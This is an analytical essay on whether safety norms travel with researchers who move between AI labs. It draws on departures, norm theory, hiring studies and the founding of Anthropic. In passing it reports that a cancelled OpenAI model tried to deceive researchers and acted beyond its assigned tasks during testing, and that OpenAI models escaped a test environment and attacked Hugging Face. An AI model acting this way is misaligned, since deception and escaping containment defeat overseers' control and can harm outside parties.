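# Do safety norms move with staff between AI labs?

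## Safety norms at AI labs and the staff who moved

Safety norms at AI labs are shared expectations about what staff must do to keep their lab's models from causing harm. Staff enforce these norms on each other by approval, blame or refusal. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful exist, and they hire from the same small group of researchers, who are so scarce that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

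Since 2020, safety staff have repeatedly left one lab for another, founded new labs, or joined outside organizations that test the labs' models. They clearly take their skills and opinions with them. Whether they also take norms is much less clear, because a norm depends on what a whole group of colleagues will tolerate.

### The labs and their safety staff

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. In a year-end update, OpenAI (2020) described its mission as achieving general-purpose AI that is safe, reliable and beneficial to all humanity. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and presents itself as a company built around safety. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, makes the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Brain research team with DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014. Microsoft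 AI, a division Microsoft set up in 2024, builds Microsoft's own models. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models.

Safety staff are the people at these companies whose job is to study or reduce harm from AI models. Their work varies. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI from 2024 to 2026, covered three areas: alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend; reward systems that use explicit rules to score a model's behavior in training; and tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether a model posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Other safety work is closer to everyday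 use. *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* (The Decoder) reports that Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress.

Some safety staff mainly write the rules that the lab sets itself and the reports released with each new model. Policy staff overlap with this group, but they also deal with governments. OpenAI, for example, has announced its support for four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on biological threats. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its safety and security practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Policy staff need not come from another lab. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's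 AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

### Norm, practice and policy

Before a lab releases a new model, some of its staff usually test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on its own. If they do this every time, the lab has a safety practice, whether or not anyone considers the testing a duty. If the lab has committed in writing to testing, it has a safety policy. If colleagues would refuse to skip the tests, or would at least think badly of anyone who proposed it, the lab has a safety norm.

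Outsiders can read a lab's policies and often observe its practices, since labs publish test results when they launch a model. But a norm is mostly invisible until someone tries to break it, for instance when testing is late and executives want to keep the launch date.

*Norms*, by Williams and Gibbs, defines a norm as a shared idea of desirable behavior, not a statistical average of what people do. Norms can influence behavior without being written down, as Kelly, Westra and Setman note in an encyclopedia entry on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a line of work that models norms as equilibria, stable patterns in which each person's expectations about the others help keep everyone complying. On this view, a norm can persist even when it is inefficient and widely unpopular. The view also suggests why a single new hire may have trouble bringing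 a norm along. The newcomer may still expect everyone to wait for the test results, but the new colleagues don't yet expect it of each other.

At OpenAI, careful behavior came well before the written rules. In 2019 the company held back its GPT-2 language model over concerns about malicious uses, a decision that OpenAI later recalled in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It also had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023. Its first Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards, came only on December 18, 2023, the date given in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. (The GPT-2 decision is weak evidence of a lasting norm. In the same statement OpenAI associated it with a way of thinking that leads to caution out of proportion to a system's apparent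 power, and which the company has since given up.)

A policy can also exist without a norm behind it. Under a later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. How much this restrains anyone depends on what people count as sufficient. It also depends on what staff would do if leadership rejected a recommendation they thought was right, which a written policy can't determine in advance.

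David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained of roughly this gap when he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) paraphrases him as blaming the culture rather than a missing rule. His essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and falls short of the care he believes it needs. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These are all practices, and they may well be good ones, but they don't really address a complaint about what colleagues expect of one another.

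There is also evidence on OpenAI's side. A few days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that the company had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal testing the model had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI therefore canceled a product because of tests its staff ran, but it is harder to say whether a norm led to the decision. Staff may have refused to ship the model, or executives may have applied the written policy. They may also have feared another scandal, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that summer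 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin notes.

The cancellation and Robinson's complaint are also compatible, because "safety culture" consists of separate norms, and a lab can have some without others. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. A firm norm against skipping tests before release doesn't prevent accidents during those tests.

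Some staff may also still expect a lab to follow a safety rule after it has dropped the rule. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, as Curi reported. Open blame like this from inside a company is one way people enforce norms. The endorsements don't show that most of Anthropic's staff agree, or that they would act on the old pledge.

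### The main moves since 2020

- **December 2020 to 2021:** Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with what OpenAI called "a handful" of colleagues, and the group founded Anthropic.
- **July 2023:** Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind researcher, joined Elon Musk in founding xAI.
- **March 2024:** Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became head of Microsoft AI.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned, and joined Anthropic later that month, as The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* records.
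- **By August 2024:** More OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had resigned, and their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the likely reasons with Fortune (2024).
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned and the company disbanded the AGI readiness team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.
- **January 2026:** Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team.
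- **February 2026:** Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to the post of OpenAI's head of preparedness, as Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI became public.
- **Late August 2026:** Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and, as Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, planned to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.
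- **September 9, 2026:** Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*.
- **October 3, 2026:** David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic*.

Moves like these make the news because the people are senior or speak out. Other moves get less attention. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, mentions several former OpenAI staff who had already gone to Anthropic by July 2026. The well-documented cases therefore over-represent people with strong views and some power to act on them. These people are probably the most able to bring a norm into a new workplace, so their cases are likely to overstate how much an ordinary hire carries over.

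The moves also differ in kind. Amodei's group founded a new company and could set its rules from the start. Vallone and Scandinaro joined organizations that already had rules and habits. Robinson and Coxon attracted attention for leaving, and their cases are mostly relevant to the labs they left.

### People, institutions or a profession

There are three plausible answers to the question of where a safety norm resides, and different norms may call for different answers.

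Safety norms may depend on individual researchers, who insist on finishing the tests, persuade or shame their colleagues into doing the same, and take that insistence with them when they leave. Departing staff often talk as though this were so. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" there (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). If norms do move this way, a lab that hires such a researcher should soon behave differently on the matters that person cared about, and the lab that lost the researcher should become less careful about them. Complaints like Leike's are a poor test of this, because he says the decline came before he left, and it may have caused his departure.

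Norms may instead belong to institutions, and depend on who can block a launch, what happens to an employee who raises an alarm, and which behavior earns promotion. New staff learn these things within months, whatever they believed before. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to support this view, since it came after Amodei, Leike and Brundage had all left, and about two months after the news that Heidecke was leaving. Robinson's account also supports it. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company still falls short. If he is right, a lab that hires good people won't necessarily get their standards.

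Safety norms may instead belong to a profession that spans the labs, much as doctors keep to many of the same standards whichever hospital employs them. Amodei's farewell to OpenAI in 2020 partly reflected this idea. He told coworkers that the two groups shared the goal of safe AGI and that everyone in the field had to work together. Since then, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed joint letters at tense moments between the companies and the government, and more than 1,000 people have backed a petition on pacing frontier AI development, Curi reports. If the norms do belong to the profession, they should appear even at labs that have never exchanged staff, and a change of employer should matter little.

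AI research has no licensing body that could strike off a researcher who skips a test, so its members can enforce a norm only by criticizing, signing letters or quitting. To supply the standards he found missing, Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup and plan slowly and carefully. He writes that the labs "don't know how – but other people do".

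## How hiring can carry a norm, and how to tell that it did

Two AI labs can end up with the same safety norm without anyone carrying it from one to the other. A new law may have led both to test more carefully, or one may have copied what the other published. If a researcher happened to move between them in the same year, the move will look like the reason, so an observer has to rule out the other explanations before crediting the researcher.

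### Five conditions for transfer

A norm has transferred if it took hold at the destination lab because someone who held it at the source lab arrived. For that to be the case, five things must be true:

1. The source lab had the norm.
2. The person who moved held it.
3. The destination lab lacked it.
4. It appeared at the destination after the move.
5. No common cause explains why both labs have it.

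Suppose the norm is that nobody launches a model until the planned tests for dangerous abilities are finished. It isn't enough that launches at the source lab usually waited for the tests, since a relaxed schedule would produce the same record. Colleagues must have expected each other to wait. Some well-known departures may fail this condition. If Jan Leike was right that OpenAI's safety culture had already declined when he left, he took a personal conviction to Anthropic, and not a norm that OpenAI as a whole still had. (His own team may well have had it. A norm can belong to a small team inside a large company, in which case the team is the source.)

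The person who moved must also have accepted the norm. Some people wait for test results only because their colleagues would otherwise blame them, and they stop waiting when they change jobs. Even someone who believes in the norm may adapt to the new lab. *Flowing with the Current and Making Waves* (Lee and Whitson, 2025) argues that people who move between institutions feel a loss of personal control and try to regain it both by applying the rules they learned before and by absorbing the rules of the new place. This argument is theoretical, but if it's right, a mover's commitment to the norm could fade at about the time they have enough standing to spread it.

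Outsiders will find it hard to establish that the hiring lab lacked the norm before the hire, because staff may have held it without yet having to invoke it. If tests run late for the first time and a new hire is the first to object, the hire may get credit for a norm that everyone else already held.

A norm has appeared at the destination lab only if people other than the new hire hold it. When a new hire refuses to approve an untested model, the refusal reflects a personal standard unless colleagues who never worked at the source lab would refuse too.

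The common-cause condition covers anything that would have produced the norm at both labs anyway, such as a law, an accident that frightened the whole industry, or training that staff at both labs shared. All five conditions also apply to safety practices, which are much easier to check because they leave records.

### Imitation and selection

Imitation can also explain why two labs share a norm. Suppose Lab A publishes a detailed account of how it tests whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Journalists ask Lab B why it does nothing similar. Lab B builds the same tests from the published account, and its staff come to regard them as a duty. Six months later it hires a researcher from Lab A to expand the team. Lab B now has Lab A's norm and one of Lab A's former staff, but it adopted the norm before the researcher arrived.

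The other rival explanation is selection. Suppose a researcher at Lab A is one of the few there who would never launch before the tests are finished. The researcher learns that most of Lab B's staff feel the same way, and moves there for that reason. A survey a year later would find a close match between the newcomer's views and Lab B's norm, even though the newcomer had done nothing to change that norm.

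Employers select too, and this kind of selection is harder to detect. A lab that has decided to take testing more seriously will look for someone to run the tests. The decision came before the hire, and another competent person might have served just as well, but the norm appears only after the person arrives, as it would if they had brought it with them.

*Markets for Inventors*, which used patent data to follow inventors at IBM, found that rival firms were more likely to hire some inventors than others, depending partly on the quality of their work. People who move are therefore not a random sample of a lab's staff. The paper concerns technical knowledge, not norms, but the same caution applies to safety researchers. If a lab becomes more careful after hiring a very good one, the cause may be that person's talent, or whatever made the lab attractive to them, rather than anything they learned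 at their previous lab.

Small details can help separate these explanations. If two labs both test their models before release, it is hard to tell where either got the idea. But if both use the same odd cutoff for calling a result dangerous, and the source lab never published it, independent invention and imitation both become unlikely. Unpublished details are also the ones that confidentiality agreements are most likely to cover, however, so staff who move have good reason not to copy them, or not to mention it if they do.

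### A comparison that would isolate the effect

With good records, an observer could estimate the effect of a hire by comparing the lab that made it with a similar lab that didn't:

effect of the hire = (destination after − destination before) − (similar lab after − similar lab before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The first bracket is the change at the lab that made the hire. The second is the change that probably would have happened anyway, judging by the similar lab.

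In this example with invented numbers, Lab B hires a senior safety researcher from Lab A, while Lab C, which resembles Lab B, hires nobody. The numbers are the share of launches that waited for all planned safety tests to finish.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B (made the hire) | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Lab C (no hire) | 50% | 70% | +20 points |

The researcher's estimated effect is (80 − 40) − (70 − 50) = 20 percentage points. Looking only at Lab B would have given 40 points, twice as much. But Lab C improved by 20 points without the researcher, perhaps because of a new law, and Lab B would presumably have done the same.

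The word "presumably" marks the main assumption. The formula removes causes that affect both labs equally, but not a cause inside Lab B, such as a new chief executive who ordered more careful launches and also hired the researcher. Employer selection would therefore still produce a positive number. The figures also describe only a practice, so the formula gives the same result whether Lab B's staff wait for the tests because they would be ashamed not to or because a written policy forces them to.

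Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for the AI industry in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to trace how AI workers moved between publicly listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company by PageRank, which is high when a company hires from other companies with high scores. They then identified 139 companies whose rank had risen sharply, and matched each with a company in the same industry and region that had been on a similar path but had no such rise.

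After the jump, the company's market value (including its debt, less its cash) rose by about 10% relative to the matched company, with a wide margin of error of roughly 1% to 21%. In a separate analysis of 3,329 companies, Li and colleagues found that a company one standard deviation more central than usual was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after accounting for how many AI workers it employed.

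None of this measures safety, or even knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that improving business prospects could attract both talented staff and investors. That would be a common cause of the kind that rules out transfer. Their method also counts a job as AI-related if its title or description contains one of 213 terms, so it doesn't separate a researcher who tests for dangerous abilities from an engineer who improves ad targeting. The data also exclude moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, because they cover only listed companies and both were privately held in those years.

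Still, the study had 139 events and thousands of possible comparison companies. A similar study of safety norms would have only a handful of labs, which would cause several problems.

One problem is that no lab is an unaffected comparison. Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic and Dylan Scandinaro's move the other way came a month apart. If each brought norms along, subtracting one lab's change from the other's would hide part of both effects. The lab most similar to the destination is often the source, which may have become less careful because it lost the person. Suppose the comparison lab in the invented example had been the source and had fallen from 50% to 40% after the researcher left. The estimate would then be (80 − 40) − (40 − 50) = 50 points, 10 of which would come from the decline at the source. The formula can also understate the hire's effect if Lab C copies Lab B's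 new habits and its own figure rises.

The result could also be due to chance. Suppose one of six labs makes the hire and then improves more than the other five. Even if hiring had no effect, that lab would have had a one-in-six chance of improving the most. Reducing that chance to one in twenty, the usual standard in social science, would require 20 labs. The number of launches is also small. If each lab in the example launched ten models in each period, one launch going differently would shift the result by ten points, half the estimated effect.

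For now, claims about AI labs have to rest on individual cases, with each condition checked against documents, dates and colleagues' accounts. Researchers who study other industries have had hundreds of firms to work with. Their results don't prove anything about AI labs, but they help show which routes a norm could plausibly take from one employer to another.

### Unwritten know-how and old habits

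Much of the knowledge that makes a safety test useful is never written down. Someone who has run such tests for years knows how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, and which odd results deserve a second look. A lab that wants this knowledge usually has to hire someone who has it.

Research on technical staff supports this route, within limits. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for firms abroad. They found that a hire was more likely to move knowledge between the firms when the new employer was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew, or when the engineer worked outside the employer's core technology. By analogy, a safety researcher would pass on the most at a lab that has no settled way of testing its models.

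The effect of a hire depends on the firm the worker leaves as well as the one they join. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records to track how AI workers moved among some 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had few layers of management and relied on rapid experiments. Hiring from firms without these traits brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think this is because staff at the first kind of firm become generalists who learn to fit AI to a business and can do so again elsewhere.

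Both studies cover only technical knowledge. An engineer can teach a new employer how to run a test without changing what anyone there feels bound to do about the result. The lab would then have a new safety practice but might still launch before the results came in. Caution also may not move between labs as easily as skill in rapid experimentation.

Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, get closer to norms. They studied 771 employees and job applicants at two call centers of a large American insurance company, including rejected applicants so that the company's choice of whom to hire would not distort the results. Because they had separate ratings of each employee's skills and performance, they could distinguish two effects of earlier experience. People who had done related work elsewhere tended to have more of the relevant skills, and so performed better. But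 among people with the same level of skill, those with more related experience performed worse.

Dokko and colleagues attribute the loss to expectations and habits people had picked up at earlier employers. Large insurers are careful about how much they pay out, and their claims adjusters commonly haggle with customers. The company in the study charged premium prices and competed on service, so an adjuster who kept haggling there performed badly, even though haggling had been part of doing the old job well. In another case, a customer complained that an appraiser was late, and an adjuster hired from a rival insurer gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. A manager thought this completely inadequate and said the adjuster should have called the appraiser personally and "read him the riot act."

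Dokko and colleagues distinguish norms, which come from a workplace's culture, from mental habits, which come from repetition. Either can make people act without thinking. The study measured experience and performance but not norms, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from norms and how much from habits. It suggests that expectations about proper work can survive a change of employer, which is part of what transfer requires.

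The study doesn't show that anyone else took up the newcomers' old habits. The researchers tracked the newcomers' performance but not whether their colleagues began to haggle. Managers in the study saw these habits as a defect, and one said that people are "weighed down by the baggage they bring in." A safety researcher who joins a faster-moving lab and still insists on finishing every test could get the same reception, with the new manager treating that insistence as a failure to adapt.

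### The authority of a senior hire

Unlike a claims adjuster, a senior hire has the authority to openly change how colleagues behave and what they expect of each other. If a new head of testing delays a launch because tests are running late, and keeps the job, the whole company learns that a launch can wait for tests. Senior people also choose whom to hire and promote, so they can surround themselves with staff who already agree with them.

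*Executive migration and institutional change* (Kraatz and Moore, 2002) provides some evidence from American liberal arts colleges in the 1970s and 1980s. Many people at these colleges believed they should teach the liberal arts rather than train students for particular jobs, so new professional programs were controversial. Kraatz and Moore found that a college was more likely to adopt such programs if its president had recently come from a college that already had them. Adoption was also more likely if the president had come from a lower-status college.

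Kraatz and Moore counted programs, but their finding is about norms, because the presidents brought different assumptions and values with them and their colleges then did something that the existing norm discouraged. The finding is therefore better evidence that leaders can weaken a norm at the organization they join than that they can install one. Weakening a norm may also be easier, because a president can override a faculty's objections with a single decision, whereas creating a new norm requires the faculty to come to share the president's view.

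Coming from a lower-status college appears in the result as an alternative to coming from a college with professional programs, so some of the presidents from lower-status colleges may have had no such program to bring. They may have cared less about the old norm, or had less to lose by breaking it. Outsiders can change an institution without transferring anything from their previous one. Employer selection is also possible, since trustees who wanted professional programs, perhaps because their college was short of students, had an obvious reason to choose a president who had run them.

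So a new head of safety at an AI lab is more likely to change things than a new junior researcher, but it will also be harder to tell who caused the change, because companies rarely pick senior leaders without some idea of what they want from them.

### What founders copy from their old firm

Founders can set norms without having to win over an existing group. When a company has ten employees, everyone comes to expect whatever the founders do, and later recruits learn it as the normal way to work. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep much of the structure they had at their founding, and later researchers have often called this imprinting.

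The most detailed evidence that founders bring that structure from elsewhere is about law firms. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips 2002) used annual legal directories to trace all 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. Of these, 137 were offshoots, meaning that at least one founder had recently worked at another Silicon Valley firm, the parent. Offshoots were less likely to fail in their first six years than firms without a parent, particularly if the founder had been a name partner, a senior lawyer whose name is part of the firm's name. The parent's risk of failure rose about fourfold just after such a departure, then declined over the years.

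Founders also seem to have taken bad ways of working with them. If the parent firm had recently failed, the offshoot's yearly risk of failure was roughly twice as high. Phillips concludes that an offshoot may inherit things from its parent whether or not they are useful. However, the study measured survival, not norms. Lawyers who leave to start a firm often take clients along, and Phillips acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of clients and contacts from that of routines.

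A second study of the same firms comes closest in this literature to testing whether norms transfer. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) examined whether 134 offshoots between 1963 and 1996 repeated their parent's record on promoting women to partner. For each parent firm, he calculated the share of its years, up to the departure of the offshoot's founder, in which it had at least one woman partner. A firm that had a woman partner for 15 of its 20 years before the founder left scored 0.75. He did the same for women associates, the salaried lawyers who rank below partners.

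Founders were more likely to promote women to partner at the new firm if their old firm had a long record of women partners, and less likely if it had long employed women only as associates. These effects canceled out, so on average the offshoots promoted women at about the same rate as firms with no local parent.

Phillips also tested for selection. Lawyers who were comfortable with women as leaders might have sought out firms with women partners and later founded similar ones, so he recorded how many women were partners and associates in the year each founder joined the parent firm. Selection did play a part, since lawyers who had first joined a firm with women partners were more likely to promote women later. But the parent firm's history still made a difference after he accounted for this. Selection and transfer can therefore both operate in the same firms, and they probably both do in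 AI labs.

It made little difference whether the founders had personally worked alongside women partners. (It seemed to matter in firms with only male founders, but Phillips advises caution about that result.) About a quarter of the founders had never worked with a woman partner, although their old firm had had one before they arrived. So the founders probably didn't bring an attitude they had learned from a colleague. Phillips suggests they brought routines, such as flexible hours or a rule for dividing work evenly among associates. A founder might copy such a rule to keep the new firm running, without thinking about its effect on women.

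If safety norms work the same way, the routines that matter may not look like safety rules. How often tests get skipped could depend more on who sets launch dates, and on whether the head of testing reports to the head of product, than on anyone's sincere beliefs.

The effect of the parent firm's record also depended on the founder's former rank. It was roughly three times as strong for former associates as for former partners. Associates had usually seen only one way to run a firm, while partners knew the alternatives and often left because they disagreed with how their firm worked. Craig Johnson left Wilson Sonsini, the leading firm in the area, to start the Venture Law Group partly because he wanted to change how it organized its work, promoted lawyers and shared its profits. Senior people therefore often have the least wish to reproduce their old employer's norms, even though they have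 the most power to do so. The group that founded Anthropic, led by OpenAI's vice president of research, looks more like departing partners than departing associates.

Only 18 of the 134 offshoots had promoted a woman to partner by 1996, and Phillips's statistical models had around 30 variables, so the size of the effects is uncertain even if their direction is right. He also observed promotions but not the expectations behind them. Phillips says future work needs to separate the transfer of policies from the transfer of the culture a founder instills.

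Transfer is also unusually easy between law firms. Their main assets are people, and the parent firm can do little to stop a departing lawyer from using its methods. AI labs depend on people too, but they also depend on very expensive computing equipment and have more legal means of protecting what their staff know. Phillips expected founders to have less influence where technology or outside pressure largely determines how a new firm must operate. As governments write more rules for AI, new labs may grow more alike for that reason alone.

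### Professional networks

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field grow alike for three reasons. Governments and other outside bodies coerce them, they copy one another, mostly when they are unsure what works, and their staff belong to the same professions. People who trained at similar universities, read the same journals and belong to the same associations tend to agree on what good work looks like, and they bring those standards to whichever organization employs them.

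Hiring matters to this last process, but it doesn't carry the norm from one employer to another. If safety researchers throughout the industry learn from the same papers and friends not to launch an untested model, a lab can acquire that norm by hiring any of them, whether from a rival lab or straight from a university. The hire may have brought a norm the destination lacked, even though the source lab contributed nothing. In terms of the five conditions, the profession is the common cause.

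Comparing recruits from other labs with equally experienced recruits from universities or independent research groups could help show whether a norm came from a particular lab or from the profession. If both groups have the same effect, the profession is the more likely source. If only recruits from a particular lab bring the norm, something about that lab matters. There are so few senior hires that a statistical comparison would be hard, but even a few well-documented cases would be informative.

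The same few labs also train many of the people who go on to found or lead their competitors. Phillips argued in his study of law firm survival that a field in which many new firms descend from existing ones should lose variety, much as a small population of animals does through inbreeding. In such a field, two labs with the same norm may both have inherited it from their founders' former employer, in which case a researcher who later moves between them brings no norm that the second lab lacked.

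## A group that leaves to found a lab: OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI lab founded by people who left another. It automatically meets one of the five conditions for transfer, that the new lab didn't already have the norm, because it didn't exist in 2020. The other conditions are harder to check. The founders chose each other, so they may have agreed about safety before any of them worked at OpenAI.

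### The departures

In December 2020, toward the end of an all-staff video meeting, Dario Amodei told OpenAI's employees that he and six colleagues were resigning to start an organization focused on safety. Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all" into the chat. Moments later, OpenAI disconnected all seven, closed their email accounts and remotely locked their laptops. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people, described the scene in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. Long Yue summarized his account in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

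Sources differ on how many people left. Roose reports that seven people resigned at the meeting. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal*, in a March 2026 article republished by To Vima, count the Amodei siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees". Both figures can be right, because the founders kept recruiting. Roose says their exit agreement gave them a few weeks to hire the OpenAI staff they wanted, in return for a promise not to hire any more for a year. In a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, users of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, tracked the later exits through LinkedIn profiles, dating Nicholas Joseph's to January 2021 and Amanda Askell's to February.

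The agreement also let the founders take some internal research documents. Most people who change labs can take only what they remember, and they can't bring a dozen colleagues of their choice. Anthropic is therefore close to a best case for transfer, and a norm that didn't transfer there would be unlikely to transfer with an ordinary hire.

Howie Lempel, then at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pieced together what many of the leavers had done at OpenAI, partly from LinkedIn:

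| Person | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research, and earlier head of the AI safety team |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
| Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan | Research on how models improve with size (Kaplan as a consultant) |
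| Tom Henighan | Technical safety work |
| Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez | Policy |
| Benjamin Mann | Security and safety working groups |

OpenAI lost much of its research and policy leadership within a few weeks. In response, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely.

### The reasons they gave

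In public, both sides were polite at first. OpenAI said it supported the move and that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Early press reports were less friendly. One, preserved in Matuschak's page of notes *Anthropic AI*, attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

Amodei has since put most of the blame on OpenAI's leaders. In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said there had been valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he believed he was working for people who were dishonest about their values. In an earlier interview that The Decoder covered, he said that although he had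 led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

The best-documented quarrel concerns a promise in OpenAI's charter, known as the merge-and-assist clause. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Amodei for an investigation in *The New Yorker*, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported in April. A passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, describes Amodei giving Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, with this clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a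 provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the promise very hard to keep. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him. (Altman doesn't remember this. In Roose's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused to give up the veto, and Amodei suspected that he had never pressed the point.)

OpenAI's leaders also had ordinary fights over power and credit. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei refused to let Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, work on the language models, and was angry about being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board. Roose reports that Amodei also wanted the safety team to have a veto over new product releases, a condition he expected Altman to refuse.

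None of these accounts is neutral. Amodei gave his 2026 interview as the head of a direct competitor, in the month that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the people who talked to reporters had their own sides to defend. But the accounts agree that he wanted more control over decisions than OpenAI's leaders would give him. This is evidence about whether OpenAI had the norm, which is the first condition for transfer, because people wouldn't need to demand a veto for the safety team if the whole company already expected to wait for its approval.

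If the norm existed, it probably belonged to a group inside OpenAI. Roose describes the Amodeis building such a group in 2020, with private Slack channels and a safety jargon that outsiders couldn't follow. A former colleague told him that Amodei annoyed people on other teams by settling arguments with a declaration that something was morally right because of safety. Within the group, such an appeal could apparently end a discussion.

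### How much of OpenAI's safety staff went

By 2022 many people believed that most of OpenAI's safety researchers had left for Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, disputed this in a LessWrong post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He wrote that, leaving interpretability aside, the main alignment group at the time of the split was the Reflection team, later renamed the Alignment team. Of its seven members, four still worked at OpenAI in August 2022 and none worked at Anthropic.

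Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was literally true but misleading. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other roles, including engineering. He had heard that Amodei took two of the company's four top engineers, though he stressed that he didn't know the details. Other safety-minded staff lost hope of doing good safety research at OpenAI after Amodei left, and some of them went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, or started their own projects. Counting only the staff who joined Anthropic would therefore understate OpenAI's loss.

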